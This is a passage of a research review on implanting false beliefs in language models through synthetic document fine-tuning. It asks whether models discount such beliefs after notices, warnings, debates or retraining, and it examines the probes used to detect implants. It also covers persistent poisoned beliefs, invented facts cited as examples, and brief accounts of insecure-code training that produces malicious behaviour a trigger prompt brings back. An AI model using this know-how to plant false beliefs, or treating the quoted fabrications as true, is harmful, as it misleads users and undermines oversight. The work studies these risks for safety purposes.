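Another assumption is that SDF has not changed the independent evidence. Sutradhar and Roger tested this indirectly by asking models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and an invented "Ondari River". After ordinary SDF on a single fact, the models were more likely to treat unrelated fictional or invented things as real, a tendency called reality drift. The small models in *What happens when you train models on false facts* also changed some beliefs unrelated to the implant. If SDF raised a model's independent estimate of the cake claim from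 0.02 to 0.2, a notice with q at 0.9 would leave the model's belief at 0.275 instead of 0.113, even if the model applied the rule correctly.

Finally, the rule requires a single number for the model's confidence, and a model may not have one if *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* is right. It could give the implanted claim a probability of 0.1 when asked and still write 450°F into a recipe.

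### When the right answer is "I don't know"

A model that puts the probability of the event at 0.635 should neither assert nor deny that it happened, though it might add which is more likely. Unlike the cake model, it has no earlier answer to go back to.

For recent events, the independent evidence may favour the falsehood, as it often did with the surprising events that Slocum and colleagues chose. A model that perfectly discounted an implanted belief that the Assad regime had survived would go back to its earlier probability of 0.635, down from 0.95. If a researcher then made it choose between the true and false versions, it would still pick the false one, and the researcher would record no discounting. Asking for a probability would reveal the drop, as would open questions if the scorer kept answers that took no side.

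Suspending judgment can also be right when the model remembers both versions of a story. Suppose it has read that Dustin Johnson joined LIV Golf and also, in the fabricated documents, that he refused. Someone then tells it that researchers implanted one of its beliefs about Johnson, but not which one. Pollock gives a parallel case in which Jones says it is raining and Smith, who is just as reliable, says it is not. The listener should accept neither report. The model should likewise accept neither version, unless something else it knows about golf favours one.

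Many philosophers accept that it can be right to suspend judgement even when your belief was correct all along. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the pilot case, the pilot has correctly calculated that she has enough fuel, but she knows that pilots at her altitude get such calculations right only half the time. The common verdict is that she should suspend judgement, though some philosophers think the warning should affect her belief without requiring her to suspend it.

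### Whether to believe the notice

The value of q depends partly on whether the notice is true. If an anonymous user says that researchers implanted the cake claim, and the model assigns a 1% probability to the user knowing this, its confidence in the claim should fall only from 0.95 to 0.941.

The context of a notice also affects how far it should move a model. Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had been "just finetuned on something false" and then immediately asked about the implanted claim. The notice is vague if read literally, but a model could reasonably guess that the question was about the false thing, and in that case q is much higher than one in a thousand.

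To give a model reason to doubt a belief, a notice must also apply to that model. Christensen argues that a warning about thin air gives a pilot reason to doubt her calculations, but gives no such reason to someone on the ground who reads the same dials. Similarly, news of an implant gives only the altered copy of a model reason to doubt its belief, and a model usually can't check which copy it is.

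False notices do least harm to beliefs with plenty of independent support. Suppose a user convinces an unaltered model that there is a 0.9 probability that its belief in 350°F was implanted. If its other knowledge of bread, biscuits and browning sugar would by itself justify 0.9 confidence in that figure, its confidence falls only from 0.95 to 0.905. A false notice can do more harm to a belief about one recent event, which lacks that support.

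Researchers might implant a belief about the notice itself, such as the belief that people who tell models about their training are usually lying. The notice and the belief then undercut each other. Pollock analyses a similar case, in which Jones and Smith each call the other untrustworthy, and concludes that we should believe neither accusation. The model would need some other reason to trust the researchers, from outside the fabricated documents, before it could accept the notice.

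Other notices are too sweeping to accept. Pollock imagines that Robert, who becomes unreliable in the presence of pink elephants, says that the elephant beside him looks pink. Anyone who accepts his report loses the reason for accepting it. A notice that all of a model's training data were fabricated defeats itself in much the same way, because the model learned from that data why researchers might be worth believing. On Pollock's analysis, such a self-defeating argument fails without undermining unrelated beliefs.

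Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, science questions along with passages that contained the right answer. Both models stated higher confidence when the passage came from an authoritative source than when it came from an anonymous post or a private individual. They were worse at judging how the answer in a passage had been reached. When passages gave the right answer based on guesswork or vague memory, GPT-3.5's accuracy on one set of questions rose from 67% to 85%, so it was evidently using their answers, but its stated confidence hardly changed. Irrelevant passages, which should have had no effect, lowered its confidence from 0.85 to 0.71. A model that becomes less confident after being told where a belief came from may likewise be reacting as it would to any unexpected text. An experimenter can test this by giving it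 an irrelevant passage of the same length.

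## Models told after training that a belief was implanted

Wang and colleagues told some of their models that researchers had used SDF on them, then asked them to answer according to what was true rather than what the training had taught. A co-author told a critic, who had predicted that implanted beliefs would be brittle, that the models could not tell which of their beliefs were synthetic and kept answering in line with the implanted ones. The co-author did not give a belief rate, the number of claims tested or the wording of the notice, so the size of the effect is unclear.

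It also does not establish why the answers stayed the same. The notice apparently did not identify a specific claim, and such a vague notice should hardly change a model's answer about cakes.

### One notice and 24 false claims

Slocum and colleagues measured how telling a model that it had been trained on something false affected its answers. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on each of 24 false claims: nine egregious, five subtle, five about events before the knowledge cutoff and five about events after it. Each copy answered open questions about its claim with and without a system prompt that began "You were just finetuned on something false." In the rest of the prompt, they told the model to answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught", and to use common sense and first principles.

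The researchers gave the same questions and notice to copies of Llama that had never undergone SDF but had the false claim in a persuasive system prompt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 such prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one. They also tested copies edited with AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that a model connects a subject, such as the best temperature for cakes, with a new answer.

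Claude 4 Sonnet scored the answers without knowing which version of the claim was true, and the researchers again discarded the ambiguous ones.

With the notice, the belief rate fell only slightly in the SDF models but substantially in the prompted ones. Slocum and colleagues plot the rates for each class of claim but don't give the numbers. They report that beliefs implanted by SDF stayed intact for most kinds of claim, but beliefs in some of the egregious claims held up less well.

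One example concerns an August 2022 referendum in Kansas, in which voters rejected an amendment called "Value Them Both" that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. In the fabricated documents, an amendment called "Value the Unborn" passed by 52% to 48%. After the notice, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed, gave the invented name and margin, and attributed them to "verified information". The prompted model answered that voters had rejected the amendment, and gave its real name. The model edited with AlphaEdit replied "I'm not bound by any finetuning" and also gave the true result, but AlphaEdit had mostly failed to implant coherent beliefs.

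Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting does not really change what a model believes, while SDF produces beliefs that survive reflection. The comparison supports that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence about how models reason from the origin of a belief. The prompted models had not been fine-tuned on anything false, so the notice was untrue for them. They also had the false claim in front of them, in a text obviously written to persuade them, so they could easily connect it with "something false". The SDF models had no such text in front of them. The prompted models may have dropped the claim because they could see where it came from and because their original knowledge was still intact.

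Another possibility is that SDF models know the truth and are only playing along with the documents. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told an unaltered model to pretend that a false claim was true. It gave the false answer to ordinary questions, but did so much less often when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. The SDF models showed no comparable drop. When a wrong answer would have caused real harm, the SDF models also kept to subtle falsehoods and false events from before the cutoff more than the pretending model did. A model that was only pretending would have had good reason to stop pretending in those cases.

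### More information, and a passage to criticise

In a further experiment, Slocum and colleagues gave models increasingly explicit warnings. They first told models only to scrutinise their knowledge before answering. They then added that some of the model's recent responses had supported a false belief. Finally, they added that fine-tuning had given the model this belief, so it should question even its deeply held beliefs. The extra information reduced belief slightly in the SDF models and much more in the prompted ones.

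This is closer to a test of causal-validity reasoning, because the fullest version keeps the earlier request for scrutiny and adds information about what caused the belief. The small additional fall suggests that the SDF models made little use of that information. The request was slightly more effective in the user's message than in the system prompt.

In another test, after a model had answered a question in line with its implanted belief, the researchers told it that the answer came from "a different language model with some false beliefs" and asked what exactly was wrong. The Kansas model objected to a side issue, whether a ban on abortion after six weeks was still blocked in court, and repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model identified the false result and added that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment.

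Asking models to criticise a passage had much more effect on egregious claims. The gravity model identified the inverse cube law as false when it appeared in a passage. In some cases, models found more errors when told that another model had written the passage than when told that they had written it themselves. Neither version required reasoning about where a belief came from. Both took it as given that the passage contained an error, so the model only had to compare the passage with its other knowledge, which is much more extensive for gravity than for one referendum.

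### What the notice asked for

Slocum and colleagues wanted to know how deeply models hold implanted beliefs. Their notice suits that purpose because a model that was merely repeating a claim might well drop it when invited to state its true beliefs. The notice is less suited to testing whether a model can judge a belief's credibility from what caused it.

From the notice, the model learns both that it has had extra training, which is an undercutting defeater, and that the content of this training was false, which is a rebutting one. If the cake model had gone back to 350°F, the researchers could not have told which of the two had caused the change. This matters less because the SDF models mostly kept their beliefs, and so responded little to either kind of information.

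The notice also doesn't specify which claim is false, though the question that follows makes it fairly easy to guess. Suppose a model starts with a confidence of 0.95 in the claim and thinks there is an even chance that "something false" refers to it. Its confidence should then fall to 0.475. A fall of five percentage points would be right only if the chance was about one in twenty, which seems low. However, the belief rate counts answers rather than measuring confidence, so a model whose confidence had dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 might still assert the claim every time, and its belief rate would not change.

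A more serious problem is the request for what the model "actually" believes. If SDF has worked, the model actually believes that cakes bake at 450°F, so 450°F is a correct answer. The contrast with what the model "was taught" does not help much, because the model also learned 350°F from training. To follow the instruction as the researchers intended, a model would need to distinguish an older belief from a newer one and regard the older one as its own. A model could fail to do that and still be able to judge whether fabricated documents are good evidence.

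The appeal to first principles makes a fall in belief after the notice harder to interpret. One of the egregious claims is that honeybees defending their colony can break the sound barrier. A model could reject that from what it knows about insects and drag, without considering how it came to believe it, so the fall may be unrelated to the belief's origin. However, ten of the 24 claims are about particular events, such as the result of a vote, which a model can't work out from first principles. Kansas usually votes Republican, so common sense might even favour the false result there.

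Another problem is that the scoring leaves out any answer that suspends judgement, which may be the right response to a notice about a recent event. It also leaves out answers with invented details that match neither version of the claim. Some questions, such as whether the Kansas amendment "was passed or defeated", discouraged a neutral answer.

A made-up example shows how much this could hide. Suppose a model gives 100 answers before the notice and 100 after it, and a third of the answers that used to assert the claim now take no side:

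| | Assert the claim | Deny it | Take no side | Belief rate without neutral answers | Belief rate with all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the notice | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| After the notice | 60 | 10 | 30 | 86% | 60% |

With neutral answers discarded, the belief rate falls by only four points, so this model would appear to have ignored the notice. The published examples show no sign that SDF models responded this way, and the Kansas model was completely definite after the notice. But researchers cannot use a small fall in this belief rate to rule out a shift toward neutral answers unless they also count the answers they discarded.

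### Models that know about the method

A model might discount an implanted belief more readily if it understood how SDF works. Future models may well understand this, because descriptions of the method are on the web and will end up in training data. Slocum and colleagues simulated this knowledge with the text of Wang and colleagues' post, from which they removed references to the specific claims they tested.

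In one experiment, they trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the post and then implanted a false claim by SDF, as if the model had read about the method during pretraining. In a second, they put the post in the system prompt of models that had already undergone SDF. Neither approach reduced belief in the implanted claims.

A model that reasoned well might have behaved the same way, so this result is not clear evidence of a failure to discount. Knowing that a method exists gives you little reason to think someone has used it on you. Most people know that hypnosis exists, and this gives them no particular reason to doubt what they believe about Napoleon. Likewise, the post by itself hardly raises the probability that any given belief was implanted. It is a slightly stronger hint in a system prompt, since the model might wonder why an operator would put it there, but the model still hasn't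 been told that it has undergone SDF.

The paraphrases may also have taught the subject poorly, since models make less use of a claim learned only from paraphrases of one text. A model that learned about SDF this way might describe the method when asked but fail to use that knowledge when answering a question about cakes. A better experiment would teach the method through varied documents and then tell the model that researchers had used it to implant one of its beliefs.

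Another of their experiments is relevant to telling a model that its belief was implanted and showing it the fabricated documents. The researchers asked models to rate how machine-written a sample of 40 of these documents looked. For most claims, the original Llama model rated them as highly synthetic. Models that had undergone SDF found the documents about their own claim more realistic, and for the Kansas referendum and the drug Relyvrio they rated them as more realistic than ordinary web pages. A model shown these documents as proof that its belief was implanted might therefore think they were genuine, which fits the comparison of SDF with hypnosis.

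Slocum and colleagues also tested whether larger models resist SDF. They implanted six claims in Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Belief stayed level or rose with model size. It was already close to the maximum on open questions, but larger models tended to favour the false claim more often in multiple-choice questions and when comparing full descriptions of the false and the real world. The researchers suggest that larger models generalise better from a small amount of fine-tuning data.

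They also implanted claims in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, using invented conversations because they could not train those models on plain documents. GPT-4.1 itself, the most capable model they tested, took on the false claims especially strongly. The researchers did not tell the models that the claims had been implanted, so the results do not show whether a larger model would be better at discounting a belief once told its cause. Every model in the experiments described here dates from 2025 or earlier, and newer models might respond differently to the same notices.

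### Longer reasoning

Letting a model think for longer may also lead it to discount an implanted belief. Slocum and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B with six implanted claims. The two egregious ones were the cake claim and the claim that programmers commonly write "ignore below" comments that make reviewers skip the code underneath. The two subtle ones were about Roman concrete and how fast Antarctica's bedrock would rise if its ice sheet collapsed. The other two were false accounts of the Kansas referendum and the approval of Relyvrio.

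The researchers lengthened the chain of thought in four ways. They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thinking, described increasingly rigorous levels of analysis, or told the model to think aloud for anywhere from five seconds to a full working day. They also set exact lengths, cutting off chains of thought that ran over and keeping the model from stopping early. In every case, they told the model to think critically about the question, the reliability of its knowledge and any contradictions with other facts.

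None of the methods consistently reduced belief in any of the three classes of claim. Longer reasoning did not help much when the model was given full descriptions of both the false and the real world. The tests stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model just repeated itself after that.

One possible reason is that once the model had taken a position in its chain of thought, whether true or false, it reversed it in at most 10% of cases. Its reversals on egregious claims were usually from the false version to the true one. On more plausible claims they were usually from true to false, so longer reasoning sometimes gave the model another chance to adopt the implanted belief. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training for reasoning does not reward models for questioning what they firmly believe. They add that future training might, but that this skill may be too specialised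 to help much in most tasks.

In these tests the researchers asked the model to consider how reliable its knowledge was, but did not tell it that anyone had implanted a belief. Any doubt had to come from the model's own reasoning, and a false claim with consistent invented details offers few contradictions to find. Telling the model that a belief was implanted would give it a reason for doubt before it began its chain of thought and took a position that it would rarely reverse. We therefore cannot infer from these tests how Qwen3-32B would have reasoned if the researchers had told it about the fabricated documents.

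### Arguments and evidence against the claim itself

Researchers can also challenge an implanted belief by arguing that it is false, without discussing its origin. Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet debate the models over four turns, with instructions to point out contradictions and convince them that the implanted claim was wrong. Prompted models often gave in. SDF models mostly held their position, except on some of the egregious claims, and often tried to persuade Claude with details from the universe context.

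Some of the arguments were weak, as in the debate about Kansas. Claude objected that a margin of 52% to 48% was too narrow to change the law so quickly, and that supporters who had promised "reasonable restrictions" were unlikely to have triggered a strict ban. The SDF model replied with invented facts about high turnout in rural counties. In the published part of the exchange, Claude never mentioned that voters had rejected the amendment. Narrow votes do change laws, so Claude's objections gave the model little reason to drop the belief. A person who knew the real result could have resisted similar arguments just as easily.

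The researchers also confronted models with facts about the world that contradicted the implanted claim, but the models still did not give it up. They often answered that the matter required "a nuanced understanding", which was vague enough to let them accept both the fact and the falsehood.

Sutradhar and Roger challenged implanted beliefs more simply. They used SDF to implant 25 false facts in Qwen3-8B, training a separate copy on 10,000 documents for each fact. A user first asked the model what it knew about a statement and whether the statement was accurate. After the model answered, the user objected, "That contradicts what reliable sources and common knowledge say", and asked it to reconsider. The user then claimed to have checked authoritative references that stated the opposite, and told the model to correct itself.

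They ran this conversation eight times for each fact, 200 times in all, and counted the belief as held only if the model asserted it at the start and still asserted it after both objections. The SDF models held their beliefs more often than a model they had trained to accept any fact placed in a marked field of its prompt. That model did better than the original Qwen3-8B with the same facts in its prompt. This order matches Slocum and colleagues' finding that models hold on to a claim under pressure better when it is in their weights than when it is in the prompt.

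Under this scoring, a model that answers "I'm no longer sure" counts as not having kept its belief, whereas Slocum and colleagues would have discarded the answer. The score is also calculated over all 200 conversations, so a model that never believed the fact gets the same score as one that believed it and then gave it up. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the objections worked.

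It is also unclear whether the model should give in. The user cites no source and doesn't explain how the model came to its belief. If the belief were true, most people would want the model to keep it, since a model that abandons correct answers whenever a user objects is of little use. An SDF model that holds firm may be treating its implanted belief as it should treat a well-founded one. Telling the model that the belief was implanted would give it a reason to treat the two differently.

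Slocum and colleagues found that the most effective challenge was a full description of the real world, which models were given as the result of an invented web search. It reduced belief in the implanted claims substantially, and by much more than asking for scrutiny or pointing out contradictions did. The same description had less effect when it came from a user, though a confident and authoritative tone increased the effect. It had the least effect in a system prompt.

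The researchers then reversed the experiment by having the search tool return the false description to an unaltered model. For most kinds of claim, that model adopted the falsehood about as often as the SDF models had returned to the truth. Both kinds of model seem to have deferred to the retrieved document. If a notice that a belief was implanted looked like an official report, a model might therefore drop the belief without reasoning about where it came from. A forged report might also persuade the model to drop a true belief.

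## Warnings and corrections delivered through training

The notices described so far reached a model in conversation, after it had learned the false claim. Researchers can also put a warning in the training text, so that the model learns the claim and the warning together. Slocum and colleagues added such warnings to their fabricated documents and found that models still came to believe most of the claims.

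### Documents marked as false

In the simplest version, every document began with a sentence that called it synthetic and "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version also summarised the universe context and identified its false details. A document about cakes would therefore begin with a notice that baking at 450°F is wrong, followed by text recommending it.

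The longer warning clearly identifies the claim the writers invented, so it gives readers reason to reject the claim as well as to distrust the documents. Someone who read 40,000 documents with that warning should be no more inclined to bake at 450°F than before. Yet the warnings weakened belief only in egregious claims and had little or no effect on more plausible ones. A more conspicuous label, "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan", was no more effective.

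Slocum and colleagues tested whether models would be more critical of conversations than of documents. They trained models on invented conversations in which the assistant stated the false claim, with a warning at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply. The warning worked slightly better in the user's message, but again only for egregious claims.

When the researchers asked the models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified the disclaimer and recognised that the documents were false. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models either do not use this ability during training or recognise the falsehood and absorb the claim as true anyway. The experiments do not settle which explanation is right. Similarly, the original Llama model could usually tell that fabricated documents without warnings were machine-written, yet training on them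 still changed its beliefs.

It is also unclear why warnings noticeably weaken learning only for egregious claims. A warning may be more effective when the model already has knowledge that contradicts the claim, as its knowledge of physics contradicts inverse cube gravity. Alternatively, warnings may weaken learning for every claim, but the effect shows only where belief is fragile. If a warning halved the effect of each document, 40,000 marked documents would have the same effect as 20,000 unmarked ones, still well above the 2,000 to 10,000 at which agreement with a false claim typically appears. Belief in egregious claims keeps growing with extra documents, so the same loss would be easier to see. Repeating the experiment with a few thousand documents would help to distinguish these explanations.

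Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, found a similar pattern in a model's behaviour rather than its beliefs. He fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights on computer code with security flaws. The model later wrote flawed code in 76.7% of tests when the training examples were labelled "DO NOT USE" and 83.3% when they were unlabelled, compared with 16.7% before fine-tuning. The label's effect was not statistically significant. However, all these rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 answers per condition, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the label.

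The model trained on labelled code repeated the warning format in every answer. It had learned the warning and the flawed code as a single pattern, and it reproduced both when users asked for working code.

### Why training can pass over a warning

When a prompt contains both a document and a warning about it, the warning can affect every word of the model's answer to a question about the document. If the question is whether the document is trustworthy, the warning is the most useful part of the prompt.

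If a document says to bake cakes at 450°F, training on it makes the model more likely to predict that figure wherever the document gives it, even if the document opens with a warning. The training loss does not measure whether the model's beliefs about cakes are correct. A one-line warning takes up perhaps 20 tokens of a document of about 500, and much of the rest treats the claim as true.

A model trained on the marked documents could learn the narrow lesson that documents with this warning give 450°F as the baking temperature for cakes, or the broad lesson that cakes bake at 450°F. If every document about cakes carries the warning, both lessons predict the text equally well, but only the broad one affects the answer when a user asks about cakes without mentioning any warning. The results suggest that models largely learn the broad lesson, though the experiments did not test this explanation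 directly.

A model can learn something narrower from a tag like the one Slocum and colleagues normally put on their documents. The untagged web pages contained little about the drug Relyvrio, so the model mostly learned to bring it up only after the tag. But few of those pages would have contradicted the false account of the drug's approval, so the model had little reason to confine the *belief* to tagged text.

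Researchers could add unmarked documents that give 350°F, which would reward a model for treating the marked ones differently. But if belief in 450°F then fell, it would be hard to tell whether the model had learned to heed the warning or just learned the correct temperature from the extra documents.

A small informal experiment at first seemed to show that a model mostly ignores a flat denial placed before a false text, but believes the text less if the framing attributes it to a known fiction author or has an expert call it false. The experimenter had tested only one claim, and later agreed that much of the difference came from the wording, or from the model learning to disbelieve that particular claim. Framings that mentioned the claim's subject had a noticeable effect, while the results for general denials were hard to reproduce.

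### The instruction that prevented belief

One variant did stop models from acquiring the false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues again used invented conversations, but began each one with a system prompt that set out the universe context, called it a "FALSE set of facts", and told the model to pretend the facts were true while talking to the user. The assistant's replies still agreed with the false claim. When tested without the system prompt, the models no longer gave the false answers.

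The same instruction had less effect at the top of documents:

| Training text | Warning only | False description with an instruction to pretend |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Less belief in egregious claims, little or no change for others | No belief in egregious claims, and less belief in general when the model compared full descriptions of the false and real worlds |
| Conversations | Less belief in egregious claims, no change for others | No belief in any class of claim |

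Slocum and colleagues suggest that a model told to pretend takes on a role, and that training then changes the part of the model used for role-play rather than the part used for truthful answers. They present this as a likely explanation but did not try to locate either part.

A simpler explanation is that the instruction leaves little for training to change. An unaltered model given the false description and told to pretend already gives the false answers to ordinary questions. It therefore predicts the assistant's replies fairly accurately from the start, and training makes large changes only when predictions are poor. A warning without an instruction contains no request for false answers. If it makes the model assign more probability to true answers, the model will predict the false text less accurately, and training could even cause a larger change.

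Research on unwanted behaviour supports this explanation. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of bad behaviour, such as code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. They rewrote the training prompts to ask for that behaviour explicitly. In four settings, the models picked up less of the behaviour and still learned most of the intended skills. Prompts that produced more of the behaviour before fine-tuning were better at preventing it when used in training.

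The models may still have learned the behaviour. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), describes models trained on insecure code under a system prompt that called the assistant malicious and evil. Without that prompt, the models very rarely showed the malicious behaviour that such training can cause. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back, and prompts that merely mentioned writing code, including "You write secure code", also brought it back to some degree.

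A model trained to pretend that cakes bake at 450°F might likewise have learned the figure but use it only in similar conversations. Researchers could test this by telling the model to pretend some false facts about baking are true, without naming a temperature. If it answered 450°F much more often than an unaltered model, it would have learned both the claim and when to use it.

Under either explanation, the model did not need to assess where the claim came from. The failed warnings also described the claim as false, but the successful variant added an instruction about how to behave, so it is weak evidence that models can discount a claim as they learn it.

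### Authorities, real and invented

Without a disclaimer, readers often have to judge a document's reliability by subtler signs, such as who is making the claim. Slocum and colleagues revised their fabricated documents in three ways. They replaced every fictional person and institution with a real, well-known one, used believable fictional names, or removed all affiliations and other marks of credibility. The models believed the claims to about the same extent in all three cases.

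In another version, Slocum and colleagues replaced technical language with everyday language, which reduced belief on some tests. Belief fell most when models had to compare full descriptions of the false and real worlds, which are highly technical. The revisions often also made the documents more generic, so they could not tell which change was responsible. The number of documents may again have hidden small differences, because models trained on the full set already give the false answer to most direct questions about plausible claims.

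Models take account of the sources given in a prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information attributed to different invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the information from a less credible source could reverse that preference. SDF involves far more repetition, with thousands of documents supporting the same claim, although its effects build up in the weights rather than in a single prompt.

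### Learning which sources to trust

Earlier research suggested that the source would matter in training too. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on facts about famous people. They used random strings of letters as aliases for the people, and the model had to infer which person each alias referred to.

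In the first stage of training, the model received definitions of the aliases along with questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings like the aliases. One tag marked reliable definitions, so if a definition with this tag linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra, such as "queen". The other marked unreliable definitions, such as one linking "abc" to Socrates when the answers about abc did not fit him. The tags had no meaning before training, so the model could learn what they meant only from how well the definitions matched the answers.

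In the second stage, the model was trained on definitions of new aliases, each marked with one of the two tags, but no questions or answers. The researchers then asked it questions about the new people. Its answers matched a definition more often when that definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, meaning that the model had learned through ordinary training how much to learn from each kind of text.

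Other versions of the experiment support this interpretation. When the tags matched the reliability of the definitions only half the time, the model no longer distinguished between the tags. When they matched 95% of the time, it relied more on the tag than on whether a definition agreed with the answers. The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion weights and was stronger in larger ones. The model predicted the text of reliable and unreliable definitions equally well, so it had learned both kinds but differed in how much it used each to answer questions.

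On the direct questions about names, definitions with a completely new tag worked better than those with the reliable tag. This does not quite fit the other results, and the researchers could not explain it.

One possible mechanism involves the direction in which each training example pushes the weights. After the first stage, new definitions with the reliable tag pushed the weights in a direction more similar to that of their matching questions and answers than definitions with the unreliable tag did. Learning a definition tagged as reliable therefore improved the answers more, even when the questions were missing from the training data. It remains uncertain what produces this alignment.

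To check whether the model looks up the tag when it answers a question, the researchers also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to identify the tag that had introduced an alias. The classifier failed with the standard word order. This suggests that a model can learn less from an unreliable source without keeping an accessible record of which beliefs came from it. If someone later told such a model that the source was unreliable, it might be unable to tell which beliefs to reconsider.

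### Why the two results differ

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model learned what the tags meant because definitions with the reliable tag helped it predict answers elsewhere in the training data, while those with the unreliable tag did not. By contrast, Slocum and colleagues put the same kind of disclaimer on every document in a run, and no other part of the training data rewarded the model for doubting marked documents. The names of real institutions had the same limitation. A model may have learned something about their reliability in pretraining, but nothing in the fabricated documents made that knowledge useful.

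A tag's ordinary meaning may have little effect by itself. In another experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and used the words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model showed better learning of the "is" statements than the "is not" statements when asked directly for a person's name, but not when asked about attributes such as the person's country.

The scale of training also differed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used one-line definitions of meaningless strings and found a small gap between two tags in the same model. Slocum and colleagues used thousands of detailed documents per claim and compared models trained on different versions of them. A small preference for reliable sources could exist in both cases but be detectable only in the first. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they used toy datasets and that the effect still needs to be reproduced with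 the kind of data used to train real language models.

A model can learn what a prefix means from longer documents if the prefix varies enough. Sutradhar and Roger taught their model to accept any fact in the marked field by changing the fact there to match each training document. On simple questions, the original model acted on a new fact without citing the prompt 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The training taught the model to accept claims rather than discount them, but the result suggests that researchers could also teach a model to heed a warning. They could train it on documents about many claims, attach the warning only to claims that other documents contradict, and then test whether the warning prevents belief in a new claim.

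*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a forum post about training models on synthetic stories and articles, argues from implicit meta-learning that models should update differently on real and fabricated documents without special training, because they are good at recognising fabrications. In the experiments with Llama, the model could recognise the fabricated documents and still came to believe them, which counts against any simple version of this prediction. A model might still learn less from fabricated documents if they had often been little help in predicting other text during its training.

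### Training a model back

Researchers can also correct an implanted belief with later training. In a student project, *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, Le-Cascarino implanted claims in one phase of training and tried to reverse them in another. Le-Cascarino used 34 questions to track how well the model distinguished true claims from false ones, and compared reversals whose training text used different styles of framing. The title suggests that reversal was less selective than insertion, but a project this small can give only a rough indication.

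Even a complete reversal would not necessarily involve discounting. If researchers train the cake model on documents that give 350°F, it may return to that figure because the new documents outweigh the old ones, even if it has no evidence that the old ones were fabricated. The same procedure could replace a true belief with a false one.

The later documents could test whether the origin of the belief matters only if they described how researchers implanted it but left out the correct temperature. They might report, for example, that researchers chose between two temperatures by tossing a coin and then commissioned 40,000 documents supporting the chosen one. If the model then became less sure about 450°F, it would have connected what it had learned about its training with what it believed about cakes, without being told in the prompt that the belief was implanted. The paraphrased post about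 SDF that Slocum and colleagues used in training could not test this, because it described the method in general and came before the implant. However, the new documents would probably have to mention 450°F to identify the belief, and the experiments with disclaimers suggest that repeating a false claim can strengthen belief in it, even in a text that calls the claim fabricated.

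## Why an implanted belief can survive the notice

To act on a notice that a belief was implanted, a model has to connect the notice with the right belief, find other evidence about the claim, weigh that evidence sensibly, and treat the claim as open to doubt. A failure at any of these points could explain why the Llama models kept most of their false beliefs after Slocum and colleagues told them about the training. Much of the evidence comes from measurements of what happens inside models that received no notice, so it can support an explanation but can't confirm it.

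As a model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples.

### No usable record of the source

A baker who learns that a magazine made up its recipes can discard the 450°F figure she read there only if she remembers where she read it. Similarly, a model that keeps no usable record of where its beliefs came from would not know which ones to discount. A vague notice should then fail, but a notice that names the 450°F claim should work, because it identifies the belief to discount.

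SDF leaves traces in a model. To look for them, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They fitted a linear probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every subject. They call the method adversarial probing because it searches for any pattern in the activations that would expose the implanted falsehoods. Including true implants made it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising synthetic or recent training text.

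The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed every false claim about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. When the researchers left out the true implants, the probes could also use signs of synthetic training. They then caught more of the claims about earlier events but still none about later ones. For the most plausible claims, even a direct search of the activations did not distinguish the implant from ordinary knowledge.

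The probes that succeeded may have detected something other than disbelief. The researchers broke down the pattern behind one probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many narrower features. Some of these features related to falsehood, such as one that responds to conspiracy theories. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to words that mark something as normal rather than surprising. The fabricated documents used words of surprise much more often than web text did, so the probe may have partly detected the word choice of the model that wrote them.

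This habit can also affect what a trained model says. When Slocum and colleagues asked models whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, the models often named the implanted claim. A trace can therefore reach a model's answers if someone asks the right question. But many true facts are also surprising, so recognizing a claim as unusual doesn't tell a model that it was fabricated.

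Training can also leave a trace of when a model learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, in sequence. They replaced each name with an invented alias so that pretraining could give no clue. They then asked the model about the aliases and averaged its activations for each set. In a suitable projection, the six averages lay roughly on a straight line, in the order of training. A linear probe could tell aliases in the first set from aliases in the last with more than 90% accuracy, even for aliases not used to fit the probe.

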